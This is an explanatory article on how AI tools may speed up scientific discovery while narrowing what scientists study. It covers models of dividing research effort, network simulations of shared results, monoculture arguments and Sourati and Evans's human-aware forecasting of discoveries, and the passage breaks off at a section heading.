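# Human-aware AI for science: speeding up discovery without narrowing research

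## How AI could speed up science and narrow it at the same time

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) to search the literature, write code, analyse data, predict the shapes of proteins and, increasingly, suggest what to study next. Some tools are specialised for one kind of problem, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Others are large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which learn from large collections of text. Most discussion of these tools is about speed, such as how many hours they save, how many more papers a laboratory can write or how soon a cure might arrive. A smaller body of research asks whether scientists who use the same tools end up working on the same things. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024)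 linked AI use to greater success for individual scientists and a narrower range of topics across science.

In a hypothetical example, five laboratories are looking for a drug against the same disease, and each searches a different family of compounds. Each can test 10 compounds a year, for a total of 50. A new AI tool then predicts which compounds are worth testing, but it works well only for the first family, because chemists have studied that one for decades and there is plenty of data to learn from. A laboratory working on that family can now test 30 compounds a year, and more of its tests succeed, so the other four laboratories switch to it. Together the five now test 150 compounds a year and publish more, but nobody is looking at the other four families. If the best drug belongs to one of those, they will miss it.

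Everyone in this story acted sensibly, since a laboratory that stayed behind would test a third as many compounds as its rivals and might lose its funding. James Evans, a University of Chicago sociologist who has studied the pattern in real publications, told a podcast from the university that researchers take AI to the places with the most data, which have that data because scientists already thought them the best bets. Work there speeds up, he said, and "then we've over-farmed the region".

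### Output, progress and range

People who talk about "faster science" often conflate output, range and progress. Output is what a laboratory produces that can be counted, such as papers or tested compounds, and in the example it tripled. Range is how much variety there is in what the community studies, and it fell from five families to one. Progress is what people can understand or do that they couldn't before, and we can't tell from the example whether it rose or fell. If the first family did contain the best drug, researchers found it sooner because they all worked on that family. A narrow range is therefore a risk to progress, and the size of the risk depends on what could be found in the families that everyone has left.

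Researchers use the term homogenisation for a loss of variety in a research community's questions, ideas, methods or conclusions. It matters which of these have become more alike. Suppose two teams want to know why teenagers sleep badly. One suspects the light from phone screens and the other suspects early school hours, so they share a question but have different hypotheses. They may both send out the same questionnaire, or one of them may study teenagers in a sleep laboratory instead. Agreement in their conclusions is often a good sign. If the questionnaire and the laboratory study both point to school hours, the finding is firmer because the methods were different. The support is much weaker if the teams agree because the same chatbot wrote both analyses.

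AI can also narrow research in a way that even careful scientists miss. A scientist who asks a chatbot for ten research ideas may get ten quite different ones and reasonably feel that the tool has broadened their thinking. But if a thousand scientists ask and all get the same ten, the community has only ten ideas. A thousand unaided scientists might come up with two each, both close to their own past work, and still have several hundred distinct ideas between them, because their past work differs. The term for how much different researchers' work differs is collective diversity, and a scientist can't see it from the variety in their own list.

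### Measuring how alike two ideas are

Nobody can read a million abstracts and judge how alike they are, so researchers often turn the texts into numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that places a text or concept in a space where similar items lie close together. A neural network produces the list, having learned from a large body of text which words tend to keep the same company. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers each. Two are enough to show the arithmetic:

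| Item | Text | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Caffeine delays sleep in teenagers | (4, 3) |
| B | Caffeine does not delay sleep in teenagers | (3, 4) |
| C | This thin film turns sunlight into electricity | (−3, 4) |

Picture each pair of numbers as an arrow from the centre of a graph. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two arrows. To calculate it, multiply the matching numbers, add the results, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

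cosine similarity of *a* and *b* = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

All three arrows have length 5, so each sum is divided by 5×5 = 25 to get the similarity. For A and B, the sum is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For A and C, the sum is 4×(−3) + 3×4 = 0, so the similarity is 0. For B and C, the similarity is 7/25, or 0.28. A similarity of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance, which is 0.04 for A and B and 1 for A and C.

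The numbers are made up, but real embeddings can also place contradictory texts close together, as A and B are here. An embedding captures what a text is about much better than what it claims. If the average distance between a field's abstracts shrinks over ten years, that is fair evidence that the abstracts have become more alike, and a computer can apply the same measure to millions of them. But the ideas may not have changed at all. When a thousand authors use the same chatbot to polish their prose, their abstracts can become more similar in wording alone. The result also depends on which network produced the embeddings. Distance doesn't measure merit either, since nonsense is also far from good research.

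### Two meanings of "human-aware AI"

An embedding built only from texts leaves out the people who wrote them. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) include them by using publication records to model which scientists know about which subjects. They reason that a scientist who has worked on both a material and a property is well placed to wonder whether the material has that property, while a link between two fields with no members in common may go unnoticed for a very long time. This "human-aware" AI can be used either to predict what scientists will discover next or to propose plausible hypotheses that they would be slow to reach, which Sourati and Evans call "alien". In the podcast, Evans made clear that the second use matters more to him. He builds what he calls a digital double of the scientific landscape "so that we can avoid it".

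The phrase "human-aware" has an older meaning in AI planning, the study of how to work out sequences of actions towards a goal, where it describes a system that models the person it is working with. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, argued that accounting for people's mental models changes almost every part of an AI agent, from its estimate of the state of the world to its choice of action. His laboratory worked on robots that share tasks with people and on software that supports human decisions. According to *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), such a system must model its partner's capabilities to make joint decisions and its partner's knowledge to explain itself. For example, a human-aware warehouse robot would warn a colleague about a locked door only if its model indicated that the colleague believed the door was open. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape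 of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) traces the framework to theory of mind, the psychologists' term for working out what other people believe and want.

The two uses of "human-aware" have little in common beyond the name. In planning, the term refers to the goals and beliefs of one partner in a shared task. Sourati and Evans use it for how expertise is distributed across whole fields, and their model doesn't need to interact with any of the scientists it includes.

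### AI in science in late 2026

AI has changed mathematics most. It has now proved major theorems, and every few weeks it produces results that would have been startling a year or two ago. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes two from the first half of 2026. In February, the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a combinatorics problem in a few hours after he had worked on it for several weeks. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about unit distances between points in a plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that no one had thought to apply to it.

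AI has sped up laboratory science less than mathematics. Hall (2026) explains in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that this is because results are checked differently. A mathematician can test a proof against formal rules, but a biologist with a predicted protein function has to make the protein and try it in a living system.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a project of Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, gives the fullest picture of everyday use. It draws on about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, a catalogue of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average they reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which went back into research. But 41% said that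 their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and some 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved towards experiments and data collection. DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, illustrates how the backlog forms with an imaginary research group that used to find ten promising candidates a month and could test eight. With AI it finds a hundred and can test ten, leaving ninety untested.

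Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its work.

DeepTech reports that more than 60% of respondents said AI had broadened their research agendas or made them more ambitious. Nearly half said it also pushed them towards safer, more incremental projects with plentiful data and a clear test of success, and fewer than 30% said it made them readier to take risks. These are people's impressions of their own work, and recruiting through online panels may have drawn in more heavy users of AI than a random sample would. Codreanu also told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team had not looked at how good the hypotheses waiting in scientists' queues are. A broader agenda means more variety in one scientist's work, but the survey cannot show whether the 637 scientists have been adding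 different hypotheses to these queues or the same ones.

### Whether more papers mean more progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the excitement about productivity is misplaced. *Could AI slow science?* (2025) starts from what they call the production-progress paradox: the number of papers has grown exponentially for decades, but progress has not kept up on most of the available measures. They set out the evidence in a submission to two US senators, *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025). The share of papers that are disruptive is falling, according to an index that scores a paper as disruptive when later authors cite it without also citing the older work it built on. Nobel Prizes increasingly go to discoveries that are decades old. The supply of new concepts and terms in the literature has stagnated since the early 2000s.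 Scientists in surveys rate recent advances as about equal in importance to those of earlier decades, although research now uses vastly more money and people.

Individually, these measures are weaker evidence than they seem when listed together. The share of disruptive papers can fall while their number stays steady, if the total number of papers grows. The surveys suggest that each dollar buys less progress, which is different from there being less progress overall. The measures also aren't evidence against AI in particular, because the gap opened before AI tools were common, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves attribute it to academic incentives that reward the number of papers.

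Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if universities and funders keep counting papers, AI that makes papers easier to produce will lead to more papers, whatever else it does. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, describes the pressure in British bioscience, where about 19% of grant applications succeed and researchers who want to stay employed are better off choosing safe projects that reliably lead to publications. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI could also do active harm. They have collected more than 600 papers in 30 fields with flaws in their use of machine learning, often because the test data was included in the training data, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. They also worry that good predictions will make researchers less interested in explanations. Astronomers, for example, predicted the motions of the planets for centuries with models that wrongly put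 the Earth at the centre. Finally, they expect researchers to drift towards questions that suit current AI methods, as the laboratories did in the invented case, so they want funders to set money aside for fields where those methods do not apply.

One answer from optimists is that the argument is about the wrong AI. A reader commenting on the essay at the Effective Altruism Forum, under the heading *How AI could slow scientific progress*, objected that when AI leaders promise a century of progress in a decade, they mean future systems very unlike the language models of July 2025. The mathematics of 2026 has given that objection some force. Disproving Erdős's conjecture was clearly progress, but it would barely show up in a count of papers.

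The other answer is that AI could widen the range of ideas scientists explore. Kohli (2026) points out in *Daedalus* that almost no one is an expert in both genomics and high-energy physics, whereas an AI system can draw on both and make connections that specialists miss. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*. They argue that intuition leads scientists to promising parts of an enormous space of possible theories but leaves most of it unexplored, while teams of AI agents can generate candidate theories and test them against data at a scale no human group could match. In one trial they cite, their system, Denario, independently worked out the hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity well behaved.

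In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98% of the scientists who answered their survey expect AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field. But the scientists they studied had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics, and their most common reason was that AI completes research tasks faster, which is a point about output. Liao and colleagues also analyzed more than half a million of the scientists' messages and found that people exploring new research directions often ask the AI to propose what to investigate.

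The optimists' case is most vulnerable to that habit. An AI system may well reach further than any single scientist, and the Erdős result suggests that it sometimes does. But the research community will explore a wider range of ideas only if the many scientists who consult the system pursue different ones. Jimenez and colleagues, though enthusiastic about AI, warn that the diversity of methods declines when many groups query the same models. They add that the danger grows if funders then use AI naively to judge proposals, because it may favour those that look most like past research.

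## Why a research community needs variety: the models and their limits

Philosophers of science asked how a research community should divide its effort long before scientists could all consult the same chatbot. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a "philosopher-monarch" who wants the community to reach the truth and can assign every scientist to a project. He argued that this ruler would keep some scientists on ideas that everyone, including them, thought second best. One of his examples is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move a continent, so most geologists had good reason to drop the idea. A few, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing it, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did.

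### Dividing twenty scientists between two methods

Kitcher's model gives each method a "return function", the chance that the method delivers an answer if *n* people work on it. In one version the chance is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff and *k* sets how quickly the chance approaches *p* as people are added. Each extra person raises the chance by less than the one before.

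Suppose 20 chemists want to work out the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods:

chance that A succeeds = 0.6(1 − e^(−0.3*n*))

chance that B succeeds = 0.3(1 − e^(−0.3*n*))

If all 20 use A, they have a 59.9% chance of success. If eight of them move to B, A's chance drops only to 58.4%, and B now has a 27.3% chance of its own. Assuming that the two methods succeed or fail independently, the community fails only if both do, and the probability of that is 0.416 × 0.727, or about 0.30. The chance of success has risen to about 70%, and no other split does better. (Kitcher kept his algebra simple by assuming that the two methods can't both work. On that assumption the best split is 11 and 9.)

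Yet each chemist has a good reason to choose A. A chemist working alone would have a 16% chance of success with A and 8% with B. If the other 19 are all using A, the last chemist can join them and have a 60% chance, or try B alone and have an 8% chance. If every chemist only wants to be using the method that finds the answer, all 20 end up on A. The twentieth chemist adds about 0.05 percentage points to A's chance of success, but would add 3 points to the community's chance by being the first to work on B.

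Kitcher's remedy relies on scientists' ambition. Suppose there is a prize for the discovery, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. With all 20 chemists on A, each has a 3% chance of the prize, while a lone chemist on B would have 8%. So chemists move to B until 14 are on A and 6 are on B, when nobody gains by switching. (This ignores cases where both methods succeed.) The community's chance is then 69%, almost as good as the monarch could manage. But the chemists need to know the odds and where everyone else is working, which Kitcher admits is an idealisation. On a research page also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's model and a related model, and that the models then behaved quite differently. This criticism weakens the claim that ambition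 will divide the labour more than it weakens the case for dividing it.

Variety isn't always best in this model. With the same two methods but only five chemists, the best plan is to put all of them on A. Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass, where the first few people achieve little, the next few achieve a lot, and returns then level off. If each method needs all 20 chemists to reach its ceiling, the 12–8 split has a 45% chance of success, against 60% for putting everyone on A. Critical mass also makes it pointless for a single chemist to leave A. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help, because they can take a whole group with them when they switch methods.

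An AI tool can enter the same arithmetic in different ways, and the table compares two of them with the cases above.

| Situation | Chance with all 20 on A | Best split (A and B) | Chance with best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 59.9% | 12 and 8 | 69.7% |
| AI makes each person on A three times as fast | 60.0% | 7 and 13 | 71.7% |
| AI raises A's ceiling from 0.6 to 0.9 | 89.8% | 15 and 5 | 91.6% |
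| Each method needs all 20 people | 60.0% | 20 and 0 | 60.0% |

If AI only makes work on A faster, seven people can do nearly all that the method allows, and the community should send more people to B than before. But a chemist working alone on A now has a 36% chance of success, up from 16%, so each chemist has even more reason to choose A. If they all do, the tool barely raises the community's chance of finding the answer, although they may well find it sooner. If a tool instead lets method A solve problems it couldn't solve before, more people should use A.

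### Sharing results too fast

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is, but real scientists have to learn this from experiments, including one another's. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman found that sharing results widely can lead scientists to the wrong answer. He starts with four medical researchers choosing between a well-understood old treatment and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they favour, so only the last two test the new one.

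The new treatment is in fact better, but both of these researchers get a discouraging result, which has a 40% probability if the treatment is better and 60% if it is worse. All four hear about both results and update their estimates using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Now nobody favours the new treatment, so nobody tests it. Testing the old treatment gives them no information about the new one, so they never find out that they were wrong. The chance of two discouraging results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to about 56% and she would have kept testing.

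Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, the researchers formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results, while in others everyone saw all the results. The rings settled on the better treatment more often, but the fully connected groups reached it much faster. He also tested every possible network of three to six researchers, and again the groups with fewer connections tended to be more reliable but slower. In a sparse network, an unlucky result reaches only a few researchers at first, which gives others time to collect better data.

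Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). In Zollman's version, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, which made them very hard to tell apart. For groups of ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, raising the new treatment's success rate to 51% shrank the ring's advantage to less than 2 percentage points, and raising it to 52.5% eliminated it. The ring's advantage was also smaller in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better treatment every time and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

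Limiting communication therefore helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the options are nearly equal, there are few researchers, or each batch of data is small. Small batches are common in real research, so the effect can't be dismissed. But when two treatments differ by a tenth of a percentage point, choosing the wrong one does patients little harm. Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that withholding data is an odd way to deal with having too little of it. They prefer remedies that let everyone see all the results, either having some researchers keep testing the less promising option or requiring more evidence to settle a question.

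Their criticism applies to sharing less, not to variety itself. In all the models they discuss, a community does better if its members disagree for a while before they settle. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field, Zollman (2025) accepts that variety matters little for easy problems, because people will probably solve those alone. For hard problems, he finds a consistent benefit in both simulations and experiments with people. He also describes exploration as a public good, because the person who tries an unpromising option bears the risk, while the whole group benefits if it works.

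Experiments on how communication affects group problem-solving have had mixed results. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which data scientists worked on complex statistical problems. Groups whose networks passed information less efficiently found consistently better solutions. However, well-connected groups did better in at least one similar experiment, probably because people, unlike the agents in Zollman's early simulations, sometimes explore on their own initiative. In a later model that Rosenstock and colleagues re-examined, connecting every agent to every other became an advantage once the agents explored enough by themselves.

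AI systems that summarise the literature move real research closer to the fully connected network, since a result from one laboratory can reach everyone else within days. According to these models, that does little harm as long as some researchers keep testing the option that looks worse. A system that also advises every laboratory on what to test next is more worrying, because it could remove the disagreement that keeps some of them testing that option.

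### What biomedical researchers choose to study

The simulations can't show whether real scientists spread their effort well. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) studied this question using millions of biomedical papers and patents published over 30 years. They built a network of molecules, linking any two that appear in the same document. A molecule counts as important if it has many links, and a research problem counts as difficult if it joins two molecules that are far apart in the network. They used the order in which links appeared to infer researchers' typical strategy for choosing what to study.

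That strategy is conservative. Researchers mostly work close to well-known molecules, and they became more conservative over time. Rzhetsky and his colleagues then used a supercomputer to test thousands of alternative strategies on a sample of the network, to see which would uncover it with the fewest experiments. The usual strategy works well in a young field, where almost any experiment near an important molecule reveals something. In a mature field it is inefficient, because the nearby links are mostly known. The better strategies become riskier as the field ages, the opposite of what researchers did. Discovery would also speed up if scientists published their failed experiments, which would save others from repeating them.

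UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes a companion study, which found that scientists were six times more likely to study a known link than to create a new one. That ratio held steady for 25 years while the number of possible new links grew enormously. Papers that made new links earned more citations on average, but the number varied more from paper to paper, and the researchers concluded that the extra reward doesn't make up for the extra risk. The safe experiment is the better choice for a young scientist who has to publish often, just as method A is the better choice for each chemist.

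Other studies have found similar habits. *The clinical trials puzzle*, a 2023 study of drug development, found that trials keep returning to proteins that earlier trials have already targeted. In its model, trials test an average of only 21 new targets a year, and one protein is the target of 175 drugs. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* (2022) found that researchers were quicker to combine facts from papers that were close together in the citation network, which suggests that how information spreads affects what researchers discover.

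I would not, however, read the six-to-one ratio as a measure of waste.

Some of those repeat studies checked whether a published link was real, and they count for little under a measure based on newly uncovered links. The evidence for inefficiency is strongest for mature fields and for the goal of uncovering new links. It also comes from years when few biologists used AI, so AI can't have caused the habit, though it could strengthen it.

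### The argument that AI breeds monocultures

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, make the best-known case that it will. Lisa Messeri is an anthropologist and M. J. Crockett a psychologist, and they borrow the idea of a monoculture from farming, where planting a single crop is efficient but leaves the whole field open to the same pest. Their argument has five steps:

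1. Scientists want AI to do four jobs that would make research more productive and more objective.
2. They will trust it to do those jobs, and treat it as a colleague more than as a tool.
3. Research that suits AI will then crowd out other research, and AI's outlook will replace the varied outlooks of people.
4. Science with less variety makes more mistakes and misses more discoveries.
5. Scientists won't notice, because AI will make them feel that they understand more and are exploring more widely than they are.

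The four jobs are the Oracle, which reads the literature and suggests hypotheses; the Surrogate, which supplies data that would be hard to collect, for example by answering surveys in place of people; the Quant, which analyses datasets too large or complex for humans; and the Arbiter, which judges papers and grant proposals. Messeri and Crockett drew up this list from published articles, so in 2024 it reflected what some scientists hoped for. At least the first job is now routine. Liao and colleagues analysed ChatGPT messages, including many in which scientists ask what they should investigate.

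Most of the evidence on trust in AI comes from experiments with the general public. People rely on AI more when a task seems objective, when it gets harder and when their workload is heavy, all of which are common in research. But scientists seem warier than these findings suggest, judging by how much time those surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues spend checking AI's work. Checking catches wrong answers but doesn't supply missing alternatives.

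Messeri and Crockett offer a precedent for the claim that some methods crowd out others. When social scientists began to run studies online, questionnaires became more common than observations of behaviour because they are easy to put on a website. Messeri and Crockett call the result a monoculture of knowing, and expect AI to shift research towards questions that a machine can turn into numbers. More research with AI will mean less of other kinds if they compete for the same grants, jobs and attention, as they usually do. The narrower range of topics that Hao and colleagues measured is consistent with this crowding out. The argument is weakest where it assumes that AI suits only a small and fairly fixed set of questions. Language models can work with interviews and other texts that older software could handle only as numbers, and the AI that disproved Erdős's conjecture used tools that mathematicians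 hadn't thought to use.

A monoculture of knowers is a loss of variety in the people, or the points of view, behind the research. The argument against it is partly historical. When nearly all scientists came from similar backgrounds, they mistook their shared outlook for neutrality, and this became clear only when people from other backgrounds joined. Messeri and Crockett fear that AI will repeat this by presenting the views of its developers and its training data as neutral. They cite studies in which teams with varied ways of thinking solved problems better, and others in which teams of mixed ethnicity or gender earned more citations. These findings support variety among people, although citations measure attention better than truth. But the findings can't show that AI has a single outlook. Different models, or one model with different instructions, might give quite different answers, and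 researchers have to test that directly.

The fourth step is too general. The models of Kitcher and Zollman support it for hard problems and for methods with more staff than they need, but contradict it for small communities and for methods that need a critical mass. The models support another of Messeri and Crockett's claims, that more capable AI and more careful users won't remove the risk. In the example with the chemists, A is the better method and nobody makes a mistake, yet the community does worse than it could.

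Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions: believing that you understand something more deeply than you do, believing that you are exploring every hypothesis when you are exploring only those that AI can test, and believing that AI has no point of view. There is good experimental evidence for the illusion of depth. People who learn that scientists understand a phenomenon say that they understand it better themselves, and students who answer test questions with AI overestimate how much they know. The illusion of breadth, which matters most here, was a prediction. Scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that AI had broadened their agendas or made them more ambitious, but they would say this whether it was true or an illusion. Many in the same survey had noticed AI pushing them towards safer projects, though, so they aren't entirely unaware of how it affects their own work.

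Messeri and Crockett don't want scientists to give up AI. They see little risk in using it for emails, or for code the scientist could have written unaided. They also recommend that research teams include people with different training and backgrounds.

### When concentration is the better plan

There is a serious case for having many scientists work on the same question, because if 20 teams study 20 different questions, nobody checks anyone else's results. Suppose a worthless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective in a single trial. The chance that it looks effective in both of two independent trials is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400.

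Useful work also has to be finished. A promising compound needs years of further tests before it can help a patient, and new ideas don't speed up those tests. Many laboratories already have a growing backlog of hypotheses to test. Preserving variety can also do harm. Zollman notes that the arrangements that preserve it delay agreement, and that some tend to split a community into hostile camps. In medicine, such a delay means that some patients get the worse of two treatments while doctors disagree about which is better.

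The argument from replication depends on the trials being independent. If both teams use the same flawed data or faulty software, a second positive result adds very little evidence. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* examined published claims about how drugs affect genes and found that claims from centralised communities were less likely to replicate than those from communities of separate teams, which draw on different earlier papers and use different methods. Replication therefore requires many teams to study the same question in different ways. Scientists who share a hypothesis lose this protection against shared errors if they also use the same AI system to design their tests.

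Whether researchers should concentrate on one approach or spread out therefore depends on the state of the field. Concentrating makes sense when a method still needs people to reach critical mass, when the field is young, or when the better option is easy to recognise. It is also safer when mistakes are easy to catch, as in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof however many people used the same AI to find it. Spreading out makes more sense in a mature field where extra people on the leading approach add little, and where the evidence is too noisy to rank the alternatives. It is most valuable when an idea will produce no further evidence once everybody drops it, because nobody will then find out if dropping it was a mistake.

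A community can also concentrate most of its effort on one option and keep a small reserve on another. With 17 of the 20 chemists on A and three on B, the chance of success is 67%. Those three provide about 7 of the 10 percentage points that the best split would add.

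## Predicting discoveries from where scientists work

Rzhetsky and his colleagues found that biomedical researchers mostly study molecules close to the ones they already know. If other scientists behave the same way, a record of who has worked on what should reveal a good deal about what they will discover next. Sourati and Evans tested this on one kind of discovery, the first paper to link an existing material to a useful property. The material might be a compound that turns out to generate electricity from heat, or an old drug that doctors try against a new disease.

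### From papers to a ranked list

The model starts from a hypergraph, which differs from an ordinary network in that one link can join any number of items. Each paper is a link, and it joins all of the paper's authors to all the materials and properties in its title or abstract. Here are three invented papers:

| Paper | Authors | Material | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Okafor, Lind | Bismuth telluride | Thermoelectricity |
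| 2 | Okafor, Mehta | Compound X | none |
| 3 | Mehta, Ruiz | Compound Y | none |

A thermoelectric material produces a voltage when one side is hotter than the other. No paper mentions compound X together with this property, but Okafor has worked on both. She could also hear about compound Y from her co-author Mehta.

A computer looks for such connections by taking random walks through the network. Each walk starts at the property, picks a random paper that mentions it, and then picks a random author or material from that paper. Next it picks a random paper involving that author or material, and so on for up to 20 steps. One walk might go like this:

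thermoelectricity → Okafor → compound X → Mehta → compound Y

The walk reaches Okafor through paper 1, compound X and Mehta through paper 2, and compound Y through paper 3. Sourati and Evans treat each step as a rough imitation of something scientists do. A step between two authors stands for a conversation, a step from an author to a material stands for the author's experience with it, and a step between two materials stands for reading a paper about both. They ran 250,000 walks for each property. They used only papers from the previous five years because they assumed that older work no longer influences what people try. Windows of two or ten years gave slightly worse forecasts.

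Most papers have more authors than materials, so a walk that picked uniformly would rarely land on a material. In the network of energy materials, authors outnumber materials by 94% to 6%, and in the drug network they make up more than 99.95% of the total. Sourati and Evans correct for this with a parameter, α, which is the probability of picking a material divided by the probability of picking an author. When a paper offers both:

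chance of picking a material = α / (1 + α)

The walk picks a material 33% of the time when α = 0.5, half the time when α = 1, and 91% of the time when α = 10, however many authors the paper has. It picks only authors when α = 0 and only materials when α is infinite, in which case the model uses no information about people.

The next stage uses DeepWalk, a method that turns a network into embeddings by treating each walk as a sentence. Sourati and Evans first delete the authors' names, so the walk above becomes "thermoelectricity, compound X, compound Y". This sentence still places compound X next to thermoelectricity, where it appears only because Okafor connected them. They then train Word2Vec, a small neural network that learns to predict the words around a given word, on all of these sentences. This gives neighbours in the walks similar embeddings. Finally, they rank every candidate material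 by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the property's, and the top 50 are the forecast.

Sourati and Evans also tried a simpler score, the probability that a walk gets from the property to a material through one or two authors. In the invented example, with α = 1, the first step reaches Okafor with probability 1/4, because it goes to an author half the time and paper 1 has two authors. From Okafor, the walk goes to paper 2 half the time and from there to compound X half the time, which is another 1/4. The probability of reaching X through one author is therefore 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Reaching compound Y takes two authors, Okafor and Mehta, and the same reasoning gives 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64, so X ranks above Y.

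### A forecast from words alone

Sourati and Evans compared their model with one that ignores authors and learns from the wording of abstracts. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, collected 3.3 million abstracts, kept the 1.5 million about inorganic materials, and trained Word2Vec on them. They then ranked materials by how close their embeddings were to that of the word "thermoelectric". Some of the highest-ranking materials had never appeared in an abstract with that word. One compound, CsAgGa₂Se₄, ranked high because it appeared alongside terms such as "chalcogenide" and "band gap", which also tend to occur in work on good thermoelectrics.

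To test whether such rankings predict later research, Tshitoyan and colleagues trained the model only on abstracts from before a cutoff year, then checked which materials researchers went on to study. They did this for 18 cutoff years. On average, researchers were eight times more likely to study a top-50 material as a thermoelectric within five years than a random material not yet studied as one. The top five from the 2009 test included CuGaTe₂, now one of the best thermoelectrics known, which researchers reported in 2012.

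There is some evidence that the text-only method's picks have physical merit too. Tshitoyan and colleagues compared them with quantum-mechanical calculations of the power factor, a major component of thermoelectric efficiency. The top ten had an average calculated power factor 3.6 times that of the other candidates. Anubhav Jain, who helped lead the work, told Berkeley Lab that the algorithm could find "things that people should study but haven't studied so far".

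Either method can find a connection that the other misses. Words can connect a material to a property even if no scientist has worked on both, and authors can connect them even if the abstracts share no vocabulary, as with Okafor and compound X.

### How well the forecasts did

For energy materials, Sourati and Evans set the forecast date at 2001 and checked the predictions through the end of 2018. They predicted materials for thermoelectricity, photovoltaics (turning light into electricity) and ferroelectricity (an electric polarisation that an outside field can reverse). They measured precision, the share of the 50 picks that scientists later linked to the property. On average, the human-aware model was about twice as precise as the text-only model.

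They then matched about 4,000 approved drugs with 100 diseases, again using only literature published before 2001. They checked the predictions against a curated database of links between chemicals and diseases, and the human-aware method's precision was 43% higher.

The COVID-19 test had the most striking result. The forecast date was the start of 2020, and a drug counted as a hit if it entered a COVID-19 trial. Within 12 months, 38% of the human-aware picks were hits, compared with 10% of the text-only picks. By July 2021, the figures were 42% (21 drugs) and 12% (six drugs).

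Sourati and Evans's abstract describes the improvement as "up to 400%", and the University of Chicago's *Human-aware A.I. helps accelerate scientific discoveries, new research shows* repeats the number. That overstates the gain, because a precision of 38% is 3.8 times 10%, or 280% higher, and the later figures give a ratio of 3.5. The text-only model was also easy to beat. A team led from Los Alamos National Laboratory re-ran the thermoelectric and COVID-19 tests, and *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs* (Wu, Barron and colleagues, 2026) reports that 279 of 3,118 candidate drugs were in trials by July 2021. Picking at random would therefore have scored about 9%, and the text-only model's 12% was barely better. The human-aware model still did nearly five times as well as chance.

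The same network can rank people if the walk goes from a property to a material and then to an author who has worked on that material. Sourati and Evans did this for every year from 2001 to 2017 and checked the top 50 names a year later. On average, 40% had become discoverers of a thermoelectric or ferroelectric material, and 20% had discovered a photovoltaic one. They counted any author of any paper that reported at least one new link as a discoverer, so someone who publishes often in a busy field had a good chance of qualifying. The University of Chicago's account overstates the result by making it sound as if the model names the people behind each discovery. In a stricter test, Sourati and Evans took materials the model had correctly predicted and ranked authors by how close they were to both the material and the property. This was much better than choosing authors at random, though a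 list of the most prolific people in each field would have been a more demanding comparison.

### What the authors' names add

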